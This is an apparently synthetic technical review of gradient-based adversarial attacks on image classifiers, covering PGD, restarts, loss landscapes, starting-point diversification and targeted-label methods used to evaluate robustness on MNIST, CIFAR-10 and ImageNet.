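# Gradient-based adversarial attacks as local search: which loss minima they find and how much of a model's behaviour they explore

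## Attacks as a search for inputs that raise the loss

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a search for a small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Usually the model labels photographs, and the attack changes the label by shifting each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and picks a number that measures how close the model is to making the error. The attacker computes how that number responds to a small change in each pixel, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that brings the model closer to the error, and then repeats these steps from the new image.

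Researchers mostly use such attacks to measure robustness. They attack every image in a test set and report the share that the model still labels correctly, called its robust accuracy. This figure can be too high but not too low, because the search may miss adversarial versions of some images. A better attack that found them would lower the figure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran one fixed set of four attacks on more than 50 classifiers whose designers had reported robustness. They got a lower figure than the published one in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

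### Logits, losses and which way is down

A classifier with K possible labels computes K scores, the logits z₁ to z_K, and gives the input the label with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). Training usually works by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which for correct label y is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j).

The cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct label, is near 0 when the model is confidently right and grows as p_y falls, so an attacker can try to increase it directly. The other common choice is the margin, m = z_y − (the highest logit among the wrong labels), which uses logits instead of probabilities. The margin is positive while the model is right and negative once a wrong label has a higher logit than the correct one.

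The choice of loss matters, though how much depends on the model. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried seven objectives and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy was the worst, and a logit margin was among the best. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the two performed about equally on most models. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin did better on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models.

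Papers also differ in whether the attack minimises or maximises its loss. In this report, the attack loss is what the attack minimises, and it is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. The margin already has this form, and cross-entropy has it after a change of sign. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention. In many other papers, the attack maximises the classifier's own loss, which is why people describe attacks as raising the loss and finding maxima. The search is identical, so a maximum in those papers is a minimum here.

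An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks a chosen label t by minimising either z_y − z_t or the largest other logit minus z_t.

### A model with one input

Take a model small enough to work by hand. The attacker can change the input by a single number d, anywhere between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden neurons of the type called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Such a neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs 0 otherwise: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). The correct label always scores 1. The wrong label scores 0.8 ReLU(d) + 4 ReLU(−d − 0.6). The margin is therefore

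m(d) = 1 − 0.8 ReLU(d) − 4 ReLU(−d − 0.6),

and the model errs wherever m is below 0.

At d = 0, the unperturbed input, the margin is 1 and the model gives the correct label a probability of 73%. To the right, the margin falls gently to 0.2 at d = 1, so the model makes no errors on that side. To the left, the margin stays at 1 until d = −0.6, then drops steeply, crossing zero at d = −0.85 and reaching −0.6 at d = −1. The errors therefore occupy a strip 0.15 wide, which is 7.5% of the interval from −1 to 1.

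### One step, then many

The set of changes the attacker may make is the perturbation ball. For images it usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than some ε. Typical values are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the toy model the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. (Another family of attacks looks for the smallest change that causes an error, with no fixed ball; the search is local there too.)

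The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by pretending that the loss is a straight line in every direction. If g_i is the slope of the attack loss ℓ with respect to pixel i, a change δ should alter the loss by about Σ g_i δ_i. Each term is as low as it can be when δ_i = −ε sign(g_i). So every pixel moves by its full allowance, whether its slope is large or tiny:

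x′ = x − ε sign(∇ℓ(x)).

The predicted drop is ε Σ |g_i|. This sum has one term per pixel, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. Logistic regression depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, so for it the step is exactly the worst change in the ball. For a deep network, the step relies on a linear extrapolation, which is often good enough. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

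Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slope each time:

δ ← Π( δ − α sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is projection, which moves a point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. For a per-pixel limit, projection clips each change to the range from −ε to ε, and a second clip keeps the pixel values within the valid range for an image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 when training on CIFAR-10, starting each run at a random point in the ball.

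In the toy model, with α = 0.1, a run that starts at d = 0.3, where the slope is −0.8, moves right and reaches d = 1 in seven steps. The eighth step would take it to 1.1, but projection returns it to 1, and it stays there with a margin of 0.2. A run that starts at −0.7, where the slope is +4, moves left to −0.8 and then to −0.9, where the margin is −0.2 and the model makes an error. A run that starts at −0.3, where the slope is 0, never moves, whatever the step size.

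The attack also fails when it starts from the unperturbed input, d = 0, where the first neuron is exactly at its bend. Common software sets the slope there to 0, so the attack does not move. If the software used the slope just to the right of the bend, the attack would move to d = 1 and still fail. The one-step attack misses the error for the same reason.

More steps help only up to a point. With steps of 0.1, the attack ends in an error from 12.5% of starting points after one step, 17.5% after two and 20% after three, and a thousand steps do no better than three. Croce and Hein report a similar pattern on real classifiers. The loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and those did no better in the end. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Their own variant starts with large steps and halves them when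 progress stalls. Across 43 models, using cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was slightly lower under this variant (54.00%) than under the strongest fixed-step version (54.84%).

### What a gradient depends on

The run from 0.3 goes the wrong way because of which neurons are on. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of a network input lists which neurons are on and which are off, and all inputs with the same pattern form an activation region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that each region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

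Within a region the network is a linear function. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, write this out for a network with one hidden layer. Put a 1 in the vector θ for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The slopes of the logits are then

W(θ) = W₂ diag(θ) W₁,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights before and after the hidden layer. An off neuron drops out of the product and an on neuron passes its weights through. Nothing else about the input enters, so the slope is the same at every point of the region. For the toy margin the formula reduces to −0.8 θ₁ + 4 θ₂.

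| Starting point | Share of starts | Neurons on | Slope of margin | End of run | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.6 | 20% | second only | 4 | d = −1 | −0.6, error |
| −0.6 to 0 | 30% | none | 0 | no movement | 1, no error |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | first only | −0.8 | d = 1 | 0.2, no error |

A fourth pattern, with both neurons on, would give a slope of 3.2, but no input produces it because d cannot be above 0 and below −0.6 at once. This network therefore has three of the four patterns conceivable with two neurons. N neurons allow 2^N patterns in principle, but real networks produce far fewer.

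Changing the steep part of the model does not affect the slope at d = 0.3. The slope is still −0.8 if the 4 is replaced by 40, or if the second neuron is deleted so that no error exists anywhere. A step uses information about only one activation region, so a run that starts on the right moves in exactly the same way whether or not there is an error on the left.

This needs a small correction for cross-entropy. Its gradient still depends only on local information, because it combines the logit gradients at the current input using weights set by the probabilities there, but those weights change as the input moves. In the toy model, the slope of the cross-entropy grows from about 0.22 just right of zero to 0.36 at d = 1, while its direction stays the same. With three or more labels, the direction can change too.

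Rounding in the probabilities causes a worse problem. Multiplying both toy logits by 1,000 changes no labels, but at d = −0.7 the margin is now 600 and the wrong label has probability exp(−600), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 0. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes, so an attack that starts there and used to reach the error no longer moves. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and PGD had almost no success until they divided the logits by a constant.

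Activation regions differ from decision regions, which are sets of inputs to which the model gives the same label. In the toy model, the label is wrong from −1 to −0.85 and correct everywhere else. The border at −0.85 lies inside an activation region, while the activation borders at −0.6 and 0 separate inputs that have the same label. An attack can therefore cross many activation regions without changing the label, or cause an error without leaving the activation region where it started.

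Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every linear piece of a network along a line through input space. They applied it to the line from an image to its one-step adversarial version and found that it crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients further along by over 250% on average. This counts against the idea of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are nearly linear around an image, and it explains why recomputing the gradient helps. Carlini and Wagner, however, had found that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can hold, because the slope along the line may be steady while the slopes in thousands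 of other directions vary widely, and an attack needs all of these slopes to choose its next direction.

### Basins and restarts

A local optimum is a point from which no small allowed step improves the attack, and its basin is the set of starting points from which the search ends there. In the toy model, d = 1 is a local optimum whose basin covers half the interval, and d = −1 is another whose basin covers a fifth. Every point in the flat stretch is its own local optimum.

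The standard remedy is to restart the attack from another starting point. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022), which breaks well-known attacks into interchangeable components, describes restarts as a general technique from other search problems for avoiding getting stuck in local minima. If each uniform start in the toy model succeeds with probability 0.2, at least one of n starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^n, which is 67% for five starts, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty.

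The errors fill 7.5% of the interval and 20% of starts reach them, so following the slope does help. Twenty blind guesses would hit an error 79% of the time. (A guess costs one evaluation and a run costs several, so with a single input guessing is arguably the better deal. With thousands of pixels the errors can take up so little of the ball that blind guesses practically never land on one.)

But the 20% depends on the shape of the slope around the errors and is a poor measure of how much of the interval they fill. If the margin instead stayed flat as d decreased to −0.84 and then fell with slope 100, it would still cross zero at −0.85 and the errors would still fill 7.5% of the interval, but only 8% of starts would reach them.

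An experimenter also does not know the size of the basin. If it contained one in a thousand starting points, twenty restarts would find it 2% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 3,000. If n restarts all fail, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that the basins that lead to successful attacks together contain less than roughly 3/n of the starting points. This bound does not limit how many errors exist or how bad they are.

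Experiments on real networks show the same pattern, in which more search keeps helping the attacker, but by less and less. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist attack and measured its robust accuracy under increasing effort. Accuracy was 95.6% under the one-step attack, 93.2% under a single PGD run of 40 steps, 91.8% under a run of 100 steps, 90.4% under twenty restarts of 40 steps, and 89.3% under twenty restarts of 100 steps. The group also published an MNIST network as a public challenge, with its accuracy listed as 89.62% after 50 restarts of 100 steps. Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 88.21% with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each.

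Some training methods make adversarial examples harder to find by making the loss surface rougher, without removing the model's errors. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reports this for logit pairing, a defence whose robustness was overestimated by PGD with default settings. Using many restarts and tuning the step size and other settings uncovered adversarial examples that the defaults had missed.

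A search without gradients also gives evidence of many optima. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ran a local attack on each image with 1,000 random seeds. The runs on the same image ended at different perturbations, and for many images the objective values differed too. The paper presents this as proof of many local optima. That is probably right, although a random search with a limited number of steps could also stop at different points on the way to a single optimum.

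An attack can also vary its runs by targeting a different wrong label in each one. Gowal and colleagues give a toy example with three labels and a linear model, in which an untargeted run goes left or right depending on where it starts, and only the left end is an error. Two random restarts succeed 75% of the time, while two targeted runs, one for each wrong label, always succeed. The result carries over to any network that is linear across the whole ball. Targeting would not help with the model in this section, because it has only one wrong label and the difficulty comes from the bends between activation regions.

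So a gradient attack on a nonlinear function can miss an error that takes up a visible part of the ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that such methods carry no guarantee of finding even near-optimal perturbations, and that attacks lack the benign loss landscape found in training because an input has far fewer numbers to adjust than a network has weights. How much this matters in practice depends on three empirical questions. The first is whether separate runs reach optima of equal value. The toy model's two ends differ widely, at 0.2 and −0.6, whereas Mądry and colleagues saw final losses cluster tightly. The second is whether the optima are different behaviours or the same wrong label reached by another route but through much the same neurons. The third is what lies outside every basin that anyone has sampled.

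## One hundred thousand random starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Whether separate runs reach equally good optima matters to defenders as well as attackers. Mądry and colleagues wanted to train robust networks, and their method, adversarial training, puts an attack inside the training loop. The attack looks for the worst perturbation δ of each training image x with label y, and training then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss L on the perturbed images:

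min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

If the inner search keeps missing the worst perturbations, as one-step attacks do, the network trains on the wrong examples. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks had 90.9% accuracy against the one-step attack but 0.0% against seven steps of PGD. Earlier researchers had considered the inner problem intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues instead ran PGD many times on the same image and compared where the runs ended.

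### Similar losses at distant points

Their attack maximises the classifier's cross-entropy loss, so the optima here are maxima. They first recorded the loss at every step of 20 runs per image, each started from a uniformly random point in the ball, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose in much the same way in each run and levelled off after a few steps. The curves for a given image stayed fairly close together, especially on CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off at a much lower value on adversarially trained networks.

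Twenty runs can easily miss a rare basin, so the group started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and continued every run until the loss stopped rising. With two networks per dataset, this made two million runs. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

But the runs ended in different places. Distances between the optima were close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball, which is about ε√(2d/3) for d pixel values, or 6.9 for MNIST with ε = 0.3 and 1.4 for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°.

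Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between two optima. It was lower in the middle than at the ends by a constant factor, but still considerably higher than at a random point in the ball. In the toy model of the previous section, this line crosses a flat stretch where the attack has gained nothing, whereas on the real networks an equal mixture of two optimal perturbations still does much of the damage. So the optima seem to be connected by regions of high loss rather than isolated, at least along these lines.

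### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the narrow range of final losses that no first-order attack will find significantly better optima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it, even though a successful attack may exist.

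They acknowledged that the experiment does not exclude isolated optima with a much higher loss, and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

If 100,000 starts around an image find no outlier, the 3/n bound from the previous section implies that the basins of all much better optima together contain less than about 0.003% of the starting points. A basin that small can still span nearly the whole allowed range of every pixel. Real basins are not boxes, but as an illustration, a box 98% as wide as the ball in each of MNIST's 784 pixels has only 0.98^784 of the ball's volume, or about one part in 7.5 million. If a basin had that shape, 100,000 random starts would miss it almost 99% of the time.

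Five images per dataset is also a small sample. For 2.8% of test images, twenty runs of 40 steps on the group's adversarially trained MNIST network found an error that a single run had missed. Five images picked at random would include at least one of these only 13% of the time. These misses also show that a narrow range of losses can still matter, because if an image's range includes the point where the label changes, some runs succeed and others fail with nearly equal losses.

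As further support, Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks with the logit-based loss of Carlini and Wagner. This did slightly worse than PGD on cross-entropy. On MNIST, it left 94.0% accuracy, against 93.2% for PGD with the same 40 steps. On CIFAR-10, it left 46.8% with 30 steps, against 45.8% for PGD with 20. But they used PGD to optimise the logit loss too, so this hardly tests a different search method. Later first-order attacks did better than plain PGD, including the one in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), which varies its search direction more. The conjecture doesn't define "significantly" better, so it is unclear whether these attacks refute it.

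### Why right angles are weak evidence

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an angle of 90° between two perturbations does not by itself show that they exploit different weaknesses. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) made this folklore result precise. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically of order 1/√d. This puts the angle about 2° away from a right angle for MNIST's 784 pixels and 1° for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The random starting points are therefore nearly perpendicular before PGD has taken a step. The distances between perturbations add little information, because the distance between two perpendicular perturbations follows from their lengths by Pythagoras' theorem.

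The angle also counts all pixels equally, while the model may depend heavily on a few and hardly at all on the rest. PGD's sign step makes this worse, since it moves a pixel with a negligible slope as far as one with a large slope. Suppose that an error on an MNIST image depends on 78 pixels, that every run pushes those 78 the same way by the full ε, and that the other 706 end at +ε or −ε at random. Two such perturbations have a cosine of about 78/784, or 0.1, and an angle of 84°. If 40 pixels are enough, the angle is 87°. Yet in both cases the runs have found the same error and cause it through the same pixels. (More generally, nearly perpendicular perturbations can share a direction that matters to the model, even if no single pixel stands out.)

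An adversarially trained MNIST network from the same paper has pixels of this kind. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales the image and sets everything below a threshold to zero. If a pixel is so dark that no allowed change can lift it over any of the thresholds, the loss gradient for that pixel is zero throughout the ball, and PGD leaves it at its random starting value. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and wherever the filters set the background to zero throughout the ball, the final perturbations differ only because the starting points did.

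Similar losses also do not show that the runs led the model to the same wrong label. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so a run that makes the model classify a 4 as a 9 can end with the same loss as one that makes it classify the 4 as a 7.

The group also reported better evidence of variety. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, and the correlation with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. Under a linear approximation at the original image, a perturbation with a negative inner product would lower the classifier's loss. It can raise the loss only because the gradient changes along the way. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks are richer than described in accounts that place adversarial examples in a single subspace around the gradient, though it does not show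 how many distinct errors there are.

### What theory explains

A nearly linear loss would explain why the final values agree. If the loss were exactly linear in the ball, every run would push each pixel towards the same limit and reach the same maximum. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured how far the loss departs from a linear approximation around CIFAR-10 images, for networks trained against PGD with different numbers of steps. The departure was on the order of 10 for networks trained with one or two steps, and on the order of 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps. On such networks, runs should agree on the pixels with large slopes, and the right angles would have to come mainly from pixels that have little effect on the loss. The clustering of final losses on normally trained networks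 needs another explanation.

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that PGD reaches an optimum on one class of networks. Their network has a single output and one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x + δ) = Σ a_r σ(w_r · (x + δ)), where σ(t) = log(1 + e^t).

The function σ is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The attacker maximises the squared error (y − f)² over all δ in the Euclidean ball of radius ε. PGD starts from a random point in the ball and uses the gradient itself instead of its signs. The weights are random, as they are before training. The proof also assumes that the error |y − f| stays between two positive bounds everywhere in the ball. Without the lower bound, the gradient of the squared error could vanish, because it is proportional to y − f.

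If m is at least of order d^(5/2), and the ball and the step size η are small enough, then with high probability PGD comes within a distance of order √η of a local optimum in at most order 1/η² steps. The argument follows the run from the inside of the ball to its surface:

1. Inside the ball the gradient never vanishes, so every step makes progress and the run cannot stop there.
2. On the surface, a run can stop only where the gradient points straight along the radius. In a small ball, the curvature of the surface outweighs the curvature of the network at these points. Each one is then a true maximum or minimum, and none is a saddle point, which is uphill in some directions and downhill in others.
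3. The gradient changes direction so little across the ball that a run from a random start avoids the points that are worst for the attacker.
4. Near an optimum, standard results on convex optimisation show that the run closes in and stays there.

This guarantees a local optimum, which may not be the best one. For still smaller balls, Deng and colleagues proved that the surface has only one optimum, so PGD finds the strongest perturbation. As the ball shrinks, the gradients across it become nearly parallel, and eventually only one point on the surface lines up with them. Deng and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the similar losses that Mądry and colleagues saw.

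The networks in that experiment are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. For MNIST, d^(5/2) is about 17 million neurons, up to an unspecified constant, while the fully connected layer in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network has 1,024. The assumption of random weights is a bigger mismatch, since attackers care about trained models. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of training on MNIST by starting PGD near the points that were worst for the attacker. With small inputs, and therefore a small ball, the attack still escaped easily after a few rounds of adversarial training. After many rounds, escape became significantly harder.

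Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, obtained a stronger result for random weights, covering both ReLU and smooth neurons. For an input of length √d, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both roughly constant in size. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, so one step of constant length along it, tiny compared with the input, is enough to flip the sign of the output. Adversarially trained networks can resist one-step attacks but still fail against multi-step ones, and Bubeck and colleagues say that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

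### Two studies from 2026

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether the loss at which most runs level off is a good measure of how robust a network is. It used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes, and compared three copies of a small convolutional network: one trained normally and two trained against PGD, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The study calculated accuracy under attack from the worst of three PGD runs on each image.

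| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded one 20-step run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were nearly identical, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this similarity with the gap of almost 60 percentage points in their accuracy at ε = 0.2. But the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by only about 2 points, so similar curves are unsurprising. The comparison shows that the loss inside one ball is a poor predictor of what happens in a ball of twice the radius.

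Durgule also measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with ε = 0.2. The attack's direction was much less stable on the second network, but the average loss ended almost the same. Runs can reach similar losses on surfaces with different shapes, which is another reason not to infer too much from the narrow histograms.

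Durgule argues that the number of steps before the first error separates the networks better. At ε = 0.1, this separation can't be very large for the two adversarially trained networks, because roughly 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survive the attack (accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without attack).

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* repeats a search on each image, and its runs often ended at different objective values. This need not conflict with the result of Mądry and colleagues, because the search uses only the model's output probabilities, not gradients, and starts every run from the unperturbed image. The search picks a random pixel, brightens it by a fixed step and keeps the change if the objective does not get worse. Once the label changes, it stops brightening pixels and reduces the change to each altered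 pixel in turn to the smallest that preserves the error. The paper gives the number of runs per image as 1,000 in some places and 100 in others. On two CIFAR-10 images for which it maps the results, the runs left some areas almost untouched and altered different pixels from run to run in others.

Such a search can end at many different perturbations even when there is only one optimum. Suppose a linear classifier makes an error once the total brightening of an image passes some threshold. The search would brighten randomly chosen pixels until the total was large enough, so each run would end with a different set of pixels. The objective penalises the sum of squared changes, so the only optimum spreads the brightening evenly over all pixels, and none of the runs would reach it.

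## Choosing starting points and target labels so that runs differ

Mądry and colleagues started their runs at uniformly random points in the perturbation ball. Two such points are far apart in pixels, but a classifier gives them nearly the same logits. Suppose a logit is linear in the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with slope g or −g for each value. A random start changes each value by a random amount, and most of the effects cancel, so the logit typically moves by εg√(3,072/3) = 32εg. Moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the logit would change it by 3,072εg, which is 96 times as much. The ratio is smaller when some slopes are steeper than others. The 100,000 starts in the previous section therefore varied much less in their logits than in their pixels.

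### Starting points with different logits

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed choosing starting points by their logits. Their method, Output Diversified Sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw a uniformly random point in the ball, and a random weight between −1 and 1 for each label. The weights form a vector w, which is a random direction in the space of logits.
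2. Take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, w · z: x ← Π( x + ε sign(∇(w · z(x))) ).
3. Start the attack from the resulting image, and draw new weights for the next restart.

If w is 0.9 for "cat", −0.8 for "ship" and near 0 for the other labels, the two steps raise the cat logit and lower the ship logit, whatever the photograph shows. Each step moves a pixel by ε, so two steps can move it from one end of its allowed range to the other.

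Tashiro and colleagues generated ten starts for each of 100 images on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and measured the distance in logit space between starts for the same image. The mean distance was 6.41 with their method and 0.38 with uniform starts. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the variety comes from the random direction rather than the extra steps.

They then attacked published networks with 20 restarts, shortening each PGD run by two steps to keep the computation equal. Robust accuracy fell from 46.06% to 44.45% on a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, and from 43.5% to 42.3% on a network for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On an MNIST network it barely changed, from 90.31% to 90.21%. The method needs several restarts to be useful. A single diversified start sometimes did worse than a single uniform one, because a random direction can also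 lead away from the errors.

Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because those networks are less linear. This is doubtful for CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues compared logit gradients at 100 random points around each of several images and found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were close to linear near those images, while the MNIST network was not. A more likely explanation is that starting from different logits can change which wrong label the attack moves towards.

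### One run for each wrong label

In an untargeted attack on the margin, the gradient at any point involves only the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. Each step usually extends that wrong label's lead over the others, so the attack rarely switches to another. The cross-entropy gradient involves every label but weights the wrong ones by their probability, so it also favours the highest-scoring wrong label.

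The attack may be unable to reach the leading label within the ball, as in Gowal and colleagues' example with three labels. Their MultiTargeted attack avoids this by giving each wrong label its own run. It works on linear networks because each difference z_y − z_t has a single minimum value over the ball, whereas the margin can have several local minima.

Gowal and colleagues tested this on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three labels. When an error existed, an untargeted attack with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time. When only one of the two wrong labels was reachable, the rate fell to 92.39%. With more labels, the untargeted attack did worse as the share of reachable labels fell. Good classifiers, for which accurate testing matters most, have few reachable wrong labels, so the untargeted attack is more likely to miss their errors.

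On four robust CIFAR-10 networks, one run per target label found more errors than hundreds of untargeted restarts. An ImageNet network with added "denoising" layers was about as robust under MultiTargeted as the same network without them, although untargeted PGD had suggested it was more robust.

### From wide search to fine search

Step size also affects how much of the ball a run explores. Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's variant that shortens its steps when progress stalls, starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if, since the last check, fewer than three-quarters of the steps improved the loss or neither the step size nor the best loss has changed. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous movement,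 which keeps the large early steps from changing direction abruptly.

The schedule scales with the total number of steps, so a longer run spends more steps on the wide search. Its loss therefore improves more slowly at first but ends at a better value.

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) builds a similar transition into the loss. Its Guided Adversarial Margin Attack adds a term to a margin loss that favours label probabilities far from those of the original image. The weight of this term shrinks to zero during the run, so that only the margin remains. In one of the paper's comparisons, the model's accuracy under PGD was 55.61% with cross-entropy, 54.19% with a logit margin and 53.29% with the guided loss.

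Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two other methods to form AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that they ran on more than 50 classifiers:

- one untargeted Auto-PGD run on cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD on a rescaled margin, targeting each of the nine wrong labels with the highest logits
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, with the same nine targets
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 model outputs and no gradients

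An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein chose targeted runs after comparing them with five untargeted restarts. For Auto-PGD, targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy in almost every comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, but untargeted runs mostly did better on MNIST.

Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, and the highest logits are not always the easiest to raise. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, divide each label's logit gap by the length of the gap's gradient:

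(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇(z_y − z_t)‖.

The ratio divides a wrong label's logit gap by the length of the gap's gradient, which measures how fast the gap can close as the image changes. A label that trails by 3 with a gradient of length 2 is 1.5 away, closer than one that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 1. For a linear network, this is the exact Euclidean distance at which the label catches up. For a per-pixel limit, the sum of the gradient's absolute values would replace its length. MALT computes the ratio for the 100 wrong labels with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD on the nine with the smallest ratios. The ranking depends on the network being nearly linear at these distances, since it uses only gradients at the original image.

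On nine robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and lowered robust accuracy by a further 0 to 0.07 percentage points. In two of the additional ImageNet successes, the target classes had only the 18th and 52nd highest logits. MALT was about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues count at most 1,900 forward and backward passes through the network for MALT, against 9,727 for AutoAttack. AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD runs use only 1,800 of its passes, so MALT needs fewer because it drops the other three attacks. Ranking the targets adds 100 passes, and the better choice of targets makes the other attacks unnecessary on these networks.

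### Varying the direction within a run

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* instead makes a single run more varied. Let g_k be the gradient of the attack loss at step k. PGD moves against g_k, while the conjugate-gradient attack follows

s_k = −g_k + β_k s_{k−1}, with β_k = [g_k · (g_k − g_{k−1})] / [s_{k−1} · (g_k − g_{k−1})].

The new direction s_k mixes the current gradient with the previous direction, in a proportion that depends on how much the gradient has just changed. The formula comes from methods for minimising quadratic functions, where it keeps each step from undoing the progress of earlier ones. The attack then takes the sign of each component of s_k, uses the step sizes of Auto-PGD and projects back into the ball.

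With five restarts each, the conjugate-gradient attack caused more errors than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust networks. A single conjugate-gradient run from the centre of the ball did at least as well as five Auto-PGD runs on about three-quarters of the networks. Both attacks take about the same time per step, so changing the update rule can replace several restarts on these networks.

On CIFAR-10, the new attack changed the label it was pursuing during the search for 42.47% of images, compared with 1.36% for Auto-PGD. It succeeded where Auto-PGD failed on 0.68% of images, and for 96.14% of these it had ended on a different label. This is good evidence that the extra successes come from trying other labels.

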